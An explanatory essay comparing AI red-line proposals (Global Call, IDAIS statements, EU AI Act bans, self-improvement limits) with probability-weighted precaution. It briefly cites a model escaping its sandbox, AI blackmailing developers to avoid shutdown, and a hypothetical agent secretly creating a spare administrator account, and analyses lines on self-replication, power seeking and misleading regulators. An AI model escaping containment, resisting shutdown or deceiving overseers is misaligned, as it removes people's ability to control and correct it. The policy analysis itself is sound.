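# AI red lines: how fixed prohibitions differ from precaution that weighs probability, and how to tell when a line has been crossed

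## What an AI red line is and where the idea came from

An AI red line is a fixed prohibition on a capability, behaviour or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its supporters intend it to apply regardless of the estimated probability of harm, without weighing harm against benefit case by case. Scientists, campaigners and some public officials have proposed red lines mainly against irreversible harms, such as those from AI help with weapons of mass destruction or AI systems that copy themselves without human permission. The main public appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

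The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Most safety rules do depend on circumstances. A medicines regulator, for instance, will approve a drug with nasty side effects if the disease is bad enough. One of the campaign's examples of a red line is a ban on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose a general produced good evidence that an AI launch officer would raise fewer false alarms than a human one. Under a rule that weighs harm against benefit, that evidence would count and might justify using the AI, but under a red line it would have no bearing on the case, and the general could only ask the states that agreed to the ban to reopen it.

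The campaign's organisers offer examples of red lines but do not endorse any particular list, and they leave the exact definitions to negotiations between scientists and diplomats. They also argue for prohibitions on political grounds, calling red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. That may well be true, but it does not show whether an absolute rule produces better decisions than a flexible one.

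### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Red lines are related to an older idea in environmental policy, the precautionary principle. The term covers a group of principles that allow or require protection before anyone has proved harm. Writers usually sort them into weak and strong versions, although the two most quoted texts use neither label.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A government that does nothing because its scientists still disagree has therefore violated the principle, though it may still comply if it does nothing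 because protection would cost too much.

The standard strong version of the precautionary principle came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the statement. The 32 participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", with no requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible. They put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, who has to produce the evidence and loses the case otherwise.

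Both versions leave open how much protection to require. Suppose a developer's model might help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and biologists disagree about how much it would help. Under the Rio wording, the regulator cannot wait for the biologists to agree, but she can choose anything from a printed warning to a ban, taking cost into account. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer has to make the case that the model is safe. If the developer can't, "precautionary measures" follow, but the participants never specified which. They wanted decision-makers to examine a full range of alternatives, including "no action" (which in environmental law usually means not going ahead with the project), but did not require them to choose it.

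A red line settles in advance how much precaution to take. If the rule is that nobody may deploy a model that helps people make biological weapons, the regulator only has to decide whether a given model fits that description. The difficulty comes earlier, when the people drafting the rule must decide which dangers deserve a total ban before they have seen the systems it will apply to. They may ban something that would have done more good than harm, or fail to ban something that causes harm.

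A red line can still include the burden of proof from the strong precautionary principle. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. Scientists signed it as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. When tests are inconclusive, this burden of proof means the decision goes against the developer, and the red line determines what the developer must then do.

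Precaution does not by itself require red lines, though people often present them as if it does. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, argued that high uncertainty and high stakes call for the precautionary principle, and that this principle implies an urgent need for consensus on international red lines. The step from the principle to red lines does not follow from either text above. A regulator could accept all his premises and still prefer probability-weighted precaution, which restricts an activity in proportion to how likely and how severe its harm is, weighed against its benefit. Justifying a fixed ban requires a further premise, for example that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to weigh them, or that the people doing the weighing have an interest in the answer.

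### Capability, behaviour, use and outcome

Proposals for red lines also differ in whether they prohibit capabilities, behaviours, uses or outcomes. A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone prompts it competently and gives it suitable tools, whether or not it ever does so. For example, it may be able to write working malware, which is software made to damage computers or break into them. Its *behaviour* is what it actually does, in a test or in the world, such as writing malware when a tester or customer requests it. A *use* is something people do with the system, such as a criminal group running that malware against a hospital. An *outcome* is what results, such as the hospital losing its records and a month's income.

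A prohibition can apply to a model's capability, its behaviour, its use or the outcome, and the choice determines who has to obey it. A ban on the capability binds the developer, and a model that can write malware breaks it even if it has refused every request to do so. Users regularly find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get round a model's refusals. A ban on the behaviour also binds the developer, but a model that refused reliably would comply with it. A ban on the use binds the criminals and doesn't restrict the model. A ban on the outcome takes effect only once the hospital has lost its records, which is little help if the harm can't be undone.

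It is also easier to show that the model can write working malware than to show that it can't. One working example settles that it can, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that it can't, and a test that draws out no malware may just have been a poor test. An investigator cannot tell from the hospital's losses alone whether an AI system had any part in them.

The main reason to ban the capability itself, even though it is far removed from the harm, is scale. If one user in a hundred thousand wanted to attack somebody (the figure is invented), a model with a million users would have ten attackers among them, and the developer could not tell in advance which ten. But a ban would also take the tool away from the other 999,990 users, some of whom would have used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

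AI can also cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A ban on criminal uses would have applied to nobody in that case.

Advocates of red lines do not always distinguish between uses, behaviours and capabilities. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divide their examples into uses and behaviours, but define behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities. A civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, is clearer about uses. Its example is mass surveillance in public spaces, which a system may be technically able to carry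 out but which nobody may deploy it to do. For behaviours, though, the post requires one system to be "unable" to conduct surveillance and another to refuse to help with biological weapons, which are different engineering requirements with different tests. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also drew a conclusion about capability from behaviour when he told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that an AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". The inference may be sound, since a system that has escaped must have been able to, but a ban on being able to escape would also cover systems that have never done so.

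### From human-rights guidelines to the Global Call

The phrase "red line" is also used in arms control and human rights, and the AI proposals draw on both traditions. In arms control, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Špoljarić, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" on machines that decide by themselves to attack people, as the Slovenian news portal 24ur reported in *'Moralna rdeča črta' je vse bližje*. In human rights, Türk used the phrase for what states should never permit AI to do. The earliest text that the Global Call's organisers cite as a forerunner is The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which a civil-society coalition released in Brussels in October 2018. The privacy group EPIC called it "the first human rights framework for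 AI" in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018). The guidelines don't use the phrase "red line", but their twelve principles include two flat prohibitions, on secret profiling and on general-purpose government scores for citizens, and a duty to terminate any system that humans can no longer control. IDAIS first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. At its second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, 24 experts signed the consensus statement with its five red lines. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. On the second day they presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, as the research organisation FAR.AI relates in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on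 AI Red Lines*. Two months later, around the Seoul summit, 16 companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records. The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, and has since gained more, for a total of over 300.

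The 2018 guidelines were about what institutions do to people, while the later Beijing statement was largely about what AI systems themselves can do or actually do. The 2018 reasoning shows one way to justify a fixed ban without estimating probability. The Public Voice conceded in its explanatory memorandum that companies might also assign people a single all-purpose score, but thought that competition and regulation could conceivably keep such scores in check. It argued that government scores have no such counterweight, and "therefore they should be prohibited". Elsewhere the guidelines call for weighing a system's benefits and risks before deployment, so The Public Voice kept the fixed ban for a case in which it saw nobody in a position to correct a mistake.

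The Seoul commitments fit the definition of a red line less well, even though the Global Call's organisers cite them as a precedent. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" "unless adequately mitigated", and they may define those thresholds by estimates of risk as well as by capability. Their promise not to develop or deploy a model applies only if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. This is closer to precaution that weighs probability, with a ban only in the extreme case.

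International diplomacy in late 2026 has mostly gone the same way. On 10 November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, objected that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). A shutdown mechanism enables a company to do what the 2018 guidelines made a duty, but doesn't oblige the company to use it. On 23 November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Guterres closed a UN summit in Barbados with an appeal for a global framework on AI risk. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) presents this as a one-year goal, while dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a softer call for states to "begin discussions". According to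 Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the framework would cover safety tests, standards, transparency and incident reporting, and the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres also repeated his demand for an outright ban on autonomous weapons, but negotiators in Geneva had just extended their talks on those weapons to 2028.

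Before a government signs a red-line proposal, it needs to find out what a fixed ban adds to weighing probabilities, since weighing can also lead to a ban when the danger is great enough. It also needs to know what evidence would show that someone had broken the ban, and whether that evidence could appear before the harm occurred.

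## What the red-line texts forbid, clause by clause

For each clause in a red-line text, a reader can ask what it forbids, whom it binds, what exception it contains, and which of its words need interpreting before anyone can apply it. The answers often differ from what the clause's heading suggests, and two clauses about the same danger can forbid quite different things.

### The five Beijing lines

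IDAIS published its five lines in March 2024 as a "non-exhaustive list" that later dialogues would build on. Every line is worded as a limit on AI systems, which can't sign or obey anything. In the second half of the statement, the signatories ask governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and ask regulators to adopt requirements that stop systems from crossing the lines. They also want access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. The lines therefore bind developers only once a government writes them into law.

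Under the replication line, a system must not be able to "copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories count building a new system of similar or greater ability as well as making an exact copy. The line bans a capability but makes an exception for permission, and the two are hard to reconcile. To copy itself, a model has to copy very large files and run them on another computer. A model that can do this when asked can also do it unasked, unless something such as a lock on the files prevents it. If such a lock is enough to satisfy the line, the line is really about the security of the developer's computers. If it isn't, the exception never applies, because approval doesn't change what a system is able to do. The signatories did not settle which reading they meant.

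The word "and" also matters, because a company that approves a self-improvement run and then leaves the system to do all the work has given approval but no assistance. On the literal wording, it has crossed the line. The signatories left open how much assistance is enough, and an engineer who starts the run and reads a summary the next morning has assisted in some sense. They also left open whose approval counts, so a thief who stole a model and ordered it to spread itself would be giving explicit human approval. The World Economic Forum (2025) described the same danger as a behaviour, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", so a model that could copy itself but never had would comply with that version.

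The power-seeking line is the only one of the five that forbids conduct. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a system that could take over a company's network but never tries to is within the rule. "Unduly" is hard to apply because AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, gain access to things as a normal part of the job. An agent that asks for a bigger computing budget to finish on time has increased its power, though few people would call that undue. Most people probably would object to an agent that quietly created a spare administrator account in case somebody revoked its first one. The line provides no measure of power or list of forbidden acts for judging the cases in between. It also needs no separate exception, since it already permits any increase that the person judging it finds proper.

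The weapons line says that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Researchers call such an increase *uplift*, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with doing it without the system. To apply "substantially", a regulator needs to know how big an increase counts, for whom and compared with what, and the signatories specified none of these. Suppose a model raises an untrained person's chance of designing a working weapon from one in a million to ten in a million (both figures are invented). The chance is ten times higher but still tiny. The same model might not help a state laboratory at all. Whichever comparison the regulator picks, she has to estimate a probability to apply a rule that is supposed to hold whatever the probability of harm. She avoids only having to estimate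 how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

The weapons line also covers violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so it isn't clear how a lone criminal could violate one. The line makes no exception for defensive research, although a model that helps a laboratory understand a virus well enough to make a vaccine may also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

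The cyberattack line combines a capability with an outcome. A system should not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The loss depends on the victim as well as the attacker, so an attack that bankrupts a clinic with no backups might disrupt a bank for only an afternoon. Testers can't responsibly cause a real loss, so they have to watch the system attack a simulated network and judge how much damage it would have done to a real one. The signatories used "serious" instead of naming a sum of money. "Autonomously" excludes a model that writes the malware and leaves a human to launch it, even if the damage is identical. The line has no exception for security firms that attack a client's network at the client's request to find its weak points, and the client's permission would make no difference because the line forbids the ability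 itself.

The deception line is meant to protect the other four. It forbids any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross another line. It doesn't cover lying to customers or the public. Because of the word "consistently", it also doesn't cover a system that succeeds only occasionally, even though one success on the day of the test might be enough. The line doesn't require intent. If testers prompt a model badly and it does worse than it could, its designers will misjudge it, and a literal reader could count that as a violation. This is the only line that uses the word "likelihood", which here means the chance that a system will cross a line. A developer can estimate that chance without contradiction, because a red line makes only the chance of harm irrelevant.

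FAR.AI, which hosted the Beijing meeting, lost some of these details when it summarized the lines in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. It described them as a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. That wording treats power seeking as a capability, drops "substantially" and "serious", and extends the cyberattack line from systems that attack on their own to systems that help people attack. A government that copied the summary into law would have a much stricter rule than the one the scientists signed.

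### Who has to be convinced

The Beijing signatories would let developers discharge their burden of proof through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". An evaluation is much weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, because it samples only some of the things a system might do, while a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. The "or" means a developer can choose evaluation alone. The text also doesn't specify whom the developer has to convince.

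Six months later, at their next dialogue in Venice, the scientists filled some of these gaps. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) requires developers to make their demonstration to their own country's authorities, for systems they develop as well as those they deploy. It also adds *early-warning thresholds*, capability levels that indicate a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below such a threshold needs only limited testing, but above it the developer has to submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or deployment.

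Venice is stricter than Beijing in one respect. The signatories conceded that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model and can't guarantee the safety of an advanced one, so testing, the easiest of Beijing's three options, no longer suffices for advanced models. But "high-confidence" is less than certainty. A developer could satisfy the authorities and still be wrong, so some risk of crossing an absolute line remains, and the signatories did not put a number on it. IDAIS has since held its fifth dialogue, whose declaration prioritizes cyber and biological risks, including protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on the most advanced models, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

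### The Global Call's ten examples

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* itself forbids nothing. Its signatories want an agreement by the end of 2026 that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), proposes prohibiting uses and behaviours that are "too dangerous or high-risk". That is looser than the campaign's own definition, because regulators usually apply "high-risk" to things they allow under conditions. Under the scheme sketched in the campaign's FAQ, states would sign a treaty and turn it into national law. National regulators would then license and audit developers, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance.

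The FAQ also contains the ten examples, six of uses and four of behaviours. A clause is a flat ban if no condition can make the forbidden thing lawful, and only a few of the ten meet that test. One is the ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, which extends to "critical" command-and-control decisions, though which decisions are critical is open to dispute. The ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance has no exception either, though someone must decide how much surveillance counts as "mass". The third is the ban on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material. The same entry also permits AI products aimed at children on condition that they undergo impact assessments and continuous monitoring.

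The "termination principle" comes close to a flat prohibition. It would forbid anyone to develop a system that people cannot immediately shut down once they have lost meaningful control of it. No one can permit an exception, but a developer can comply by building an off-switch. The weapons example flatly prohibits only the *deployment* of systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. "Facilitate" is stricter than Beijing's "substantially increase" because it covers even slight help. But a company could still build such a system and keep it in its laboratory, where an employee might misuse it or a thief might steal it.

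The test for flatness isn't perfectly sharp, because a drafter can always move an exception into the description of the forbidden thing. The FAQ's example on autonomous weapons prohibits deploying and using weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control". One could call that a flat ban on killing without human control, or a ban on killing by machine with an exception for machines that humans control, and both versions forbid the same things. The important difference between conditions is who can satisfy them and how easily. Meaningful human control over a weapon in combat is hard to arrange, and military lawyers will disagree about what it requires. The condition in the impersonation example is much easier to satisfy, since a company may deploy a chatbot that passes for human if it discloses that the chatbot is an AI.

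The self-replication example is even easier to comply with. It prohibits developing or deploying systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving" themselves without "explicit human authorization". The organisers present it as the consensus of the scientists, but they added "significantly" and dropped Beijing's requirement of human assistance. A company that approved a self-improvement run and then let the system proceed unassisted would breach the Beijing line but comply with this one. If the developer's own staff may give the authorisation, the red line requires only that someone in the company approve the work.

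Two other examples leave large gaps. The cyber example prohibits only the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, so a company could sell such an agent to selected customers. At a minimum, the organisers want it to cover attacks that exploit *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, once AI systems find and exploit them faster than defenders can patch them. Under that wording, the same agent could cross the line this year but not next year because defenders had become faster at patching. The persuasion example applies only if the system is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations. It would not prohibit an election campaign from spreading disinformation through a system only as persuasive as the best human experts, however many voters the campaign reached.

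The organisers count some company rules as red lines already in operation. They quote an OpenAI rule for models above a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, which requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself decides when it has met that condition.

### Bans that are already law: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, *Prohibited AI Practices*, is binding law in the European Union. It forbids placing certain AI systems on the EU market, putting them into service there, or using them. It does not forbid developing such a system and keeping it unused in the laboratory. The law binds providers, who develop and supply systems, and deployers, who use them. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for private purposes.

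Most of the clauses have conditions. The ban on manipulation covers subliminal or purposely deceptive techniques, but only if they distort a person's behaviour so much that she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. Regulators therefore have to judge the probability and size of the harm to decide whether the ban applies, but they don't weigh that harm against the system's benefits. A manipulative system that meets the test is illegal even if it also helps many people.

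The EU's rule on social scoring is also narrower than the Global Call's. It applies if a score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. An AI system that lowered a library user's borrowing limit because she returned books late would probably be lawful, but a housing office could not lawfully use the same score to refuse her a flat. Another clause forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime.

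The newest bans cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

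In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the new clauses, lawmakers explained that providers may go on developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the rule if it intended the system to produce the forbidden material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. For a general image generator, then, the ban works as a duty to take reasonable care. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output doesn't count.

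The clause on child sexual abuse material also shows how a flat ban can gain an exception when it is written into law. The Global Call's version has no exception, but the EU's exempts anyone with a "without right" defence under national law. That includes police investigating crimes and testers who try to make a system produce the material to check whether it complies. Without some such exception, nobody could lawfully test for a violation.

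European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that lawmakers had rushed the new bans through the wrong procedure. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) also points out that companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited inside the EU.

### A limit "until it can be done safely"

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, or RSI, "until it can be done safely". CeSIA and The Future Society, the two organisations that run the Global Call, joined this request on 24 September 2026 with other signatories and AI Safety Connect, which holds AI safety meetings alongside the UN General Assembly. The request differs from a red line because a limit may permit some of the activity, and because good enough evidence of safety would end the restriction. It is a moratorium, although developers might find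 it hard to tell from a ban if the required proof were demanding enough.

The signatories did not define recursive self-improvement. El Cronista's *UN*, a news report on AI Safety Connect's conference that week, gives a working definition of it as the ability of models to optimise and train the next generation of systems without human engineers. Under a literal reading, a company could stay within the limit by keeping one engineer on the project. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, described a more gradual change at the conference, with AI taking over "more and more parts of the process". If she is right, self-improvement has no natural starting point, and somebody has to choose where it begins. The signatories want governments to do this by building a common, independently verified threshold from the limits that companies now set and judge for themselves.

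The September statement goes further on who is bound than the EU's bans and several of the Global Call's examples. Its signatories want an independent authority that can make developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems "including for internal deployment", meaning systems a company uses only in-house. This matters a great deal for self-improvement, which would happen inside the laboratory before there was anything to release.

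Four days later Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had also signed the statement, made a similar appeal with a different end point. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". If researchers finished that work and concluded that nobody can make self-improvement safe, someone could argue that the limit had expired under Brakel's wording, whereas it would stay in force under the September statement.

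Side by side, the clauses in the four main texts compare like this:

| Clause | Object | Exception | Open term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS: replication | Ability to copy or improve itself | Human approval and assistance | "assistance" |
| IDAIS: power seeking | Actions that increase its own power | None stated | "unduly" |
| IDAIS: weapons | Effect on people's ability to design weapons | None | "substantially" |
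| IDAIS: cyberattacks | Ability to attack autonomously | None | "serious" |
| IDAIS: deception | Ability to mislead designers or regulators | None | "consistently" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: nuclear command | Delegating launch or command decisions | None | "critical" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: scoring and surveillance | Use | None | "mass" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: child abuse material | Use to generate it | None | Little |
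| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: autonomous weapons | Deployment and use | Human control and accountability | "meaningful" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: impersonation | Use and deployment | Disclosure | What counts as disclosure |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: persuasion | Deployment for mass manipulation | Systems no better than human experts | "demonstrably" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: cyber agents | Release | Controlled release | "uncontrolled" |
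| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: weapons | Deployment | None | "facilitate" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: self-replication | Developing or deploying capable systems | Human authorisation | "significantly" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: termination | Developing systems that people can't shut down | None | "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act: manipulation | Sale, service or use | Cases without likely significant harm | "reasonably likely" |
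| EU AI Act: social scoring | Sale, service or use | Proportionate treatment in a related context | "disproportionate" |
| EU AI Act: crime prediction | Sale, service or use | Support for a fact-based human assessment | "solely" |
| EU AI Act: intimate images | Sale, service or use | Consent; adequate safeguards | "reasonable and adequate" |
| EU AI Act: child abuse material | Sale, service or use | "Without right" defence; adequate safeguards | "reasonable and adequate" |
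| AI Safety Connect: self-improvement | Recursive self-improvement, including in-house | Ends when it can be done safely | "safely" |

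## How a fixed ban differs from a limit weighted by probability

For the most dangerous systems, a fixed ban and probability-weighted precaution give the same answer. They differ on less obvious cases, and a little notation shows which ones. For any AI system, let

- q be the probability that the system has a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent;
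- r be the probability that harm follows if the system does have that capability;
- L be the size of the loss if the harm happens;
- B be the benefit of allowing the system.

If a system without the capability can't cause this harm, the expected loss is q·r·L. Weighted precaution forbids the system when q·r·L exceeds B. A capability ban forbids it when q reaches a set level q*, whatever r is.

The ban doesn't depend on r, the probability that supporters of red lines mean when they say that a line holds whatever the probability of harm. A regulator still has to judge q, because tests seldom settle what a system can do. The ban doesn't depend on the loss or the benefit either. Once the drafters have chosen q*, a system worth ten times as much to its users is treated the same.

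### Two systems on which the rules disagree

Suppose B is 10 and L is 10,000, both in millions of pounds, and the ban applies from q* = 0.1 (the figures are invented). The first system almost certainly has the capability, but its developer supplies the system only to a few vetted laboratories, so harm is very unlikely. The second system probably lacks the capability, but anyone can download the system, so harm is fairly likely if the capability is present.

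| System | q | r | Expected loss | Weighted precaution | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted laboratories only | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 4.5 | Permits | Forbids |
| Free to download | 0.05 | 0.1 | 50 | Forbids | Permits |

A fixed ban is not always more cautious than a limit weighted by probability. Critics of red lines usually have something like the first system in mind, where the ban gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 4.5. On these figures, the benefit given up is 5.5 more than the loss avoided. People talk less about the second system, where the ban allows an expected loss of 50 for the same benefit of 10.

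A regulator could deal with the second system by requiring every system to stay below the line and also pass the weighing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Touzet and colleagues, who want firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for all other risks. The first system would still be illegal under the combined rule, so defenders and critics of bans mostly disagree about systems like that one.

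Like the ban, weighted precaution sets a threshold for q, since q·r·L exceeds B exactly when q exceeds B/(r·L). That threshold changes whenever somebody revises r, L or B, whereas the ban's threshold stays at q*. The two thresholds coincide when r·L equals B/q*, which here is 10/0.1 = 100, so the ban is equivalent to a weighted rule with r·L permanently fixed at 100. With L at 10,000, that means treating every capable system as having a 1% chance of causing the harm. The fixed value of 100 is twenty times too high for the first system, whose true r·L is 5, and ten times too low for the second, whose true r·L is 1,000.

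Drafters who choose q* implicitly estimate r·L, and anyone can check whether that estimate is believable. Suppose they wanted to forbid any system with at least a one in 10,000 chance of having the capability. That would imply an r·L of 100,000, which is impossible if L is 10,000, because r can't be more than 1. To justify the threshold, they would have to argue that the loss is larger or the benefit smaller, or that building such a system is wrong regardless of the consequences.

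Some existing texts leave out different quantities. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, for example, keeps r and L and drops only B. Many companies' safety frameworks are closer to the capability ban. According to Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, these frameworks often rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to trigger safeguards once a model passes a threshold. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, which is evidence about q, but they don't measure how probable (r) or how severe (L) the resulting harm would be.

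Jackson and colleagues regard this as a weakness and review two ways of fixing it. In the first, analysts break an attack into steps and use historical data to estimate how often people attempt it, how often each step succeeds and how much damage follows. They then ask experts how much a model with a given test score would raise each figure, and simulate the whole chain many times to get a range for the expected annual damage. In the second, analysts draw a network of causes that includes the defenders' countermeasures and calculate the probability that the damage passes a set level, which could trigger a pause or an audit. A regulator could use either method in place of the fixed 100. But both depend heavily on expert guesses, because historical data on AI-assisted attacks are sparse, and Jackson and colleagues concede that well-calibrated guesses are hard to get.

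### Why a regulator might do better with less information

A regulator who never made mistakes and had unlimited time would always do at least as well by weighing everything as by following a ban. The argument for a ban therefore has to be that weighing takes too much time or effort, or that people make mistakes when they do it.

Legal scholars have studied the cost of each approach by comparing rules with standards. The content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is fixed before anyone acts. The content of a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is settled afterwards, when a court decides whether the driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when each is preferable. Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, restates Kaplow's model for an act that might cause harm, where the legislature knows only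 the probability of that harm. To write a rule, the legislature must research the harm once, in advance. Under a standard, the courts must research it each time a case comes up. Rules therefore tend to suit frequent acts, and standards rare ones. Rules also have an advantage when people can look them up easily, because more people will then learn what the law requires and take suitable precautions.

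Neither reason applies very strongly to the most advanced AI systems, because only a few companies build them and those companies can afford lawyers to interpret a vague standard. Timing matters more. If an accident can't be undone, a court that judges the act afterward is too late, which gives a rule an advantage. But a regulator can also judge case by case before any accident, by reviewing each system before its release. A ban is harder to defend against that kind of review, and the comparison depends on the mistakes each would make.

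The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the best-known account of why fixed rules can lead to fewer or less harmful mistakes. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds on. An official who could waive the age limit would correct some of those errors but add others by misjudging some teenagers. Schauer's test is to multiply the frequency of each kind of mistake by the harm it does, and compare the totals.

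Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow each of 100 AI systems. Five are dangerous, and each would cause a loss of 1,000 if allowed. The other 95 are harmless, and each would bring a benefit of 10. A ban with a crude trigger blocks all five dangerous systems but also 25 harmless ones, losing 25 × 10 = 250 in benefits. Reviewers who examine each system in full wrongly block only five harmless ones, losing 50, but they also miss some share m of the dangerous systems, which adds a loss of 5 × 1,000 × m, or 5,000m. The ban does better when 50 + 5,000m is more than 250, which means the reviewers miss more than 4% of dangerous systems, or one in 25.

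Counting mistakes without weighting them by how bad they are would give the wrong answer. If the reviewers miss 20% of the dangerous systems, they make six mistakes, blocking five harmless systems and allowing one dangerous one, while the ban makes 25. But the reviewers' six mistakes cause losses of 1,050, compared with 250 for the ban's 25. Schauer asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure with six mistakes in a thousand to one with ten. His comparison works as he intends only if the mistakes are about equally bad.

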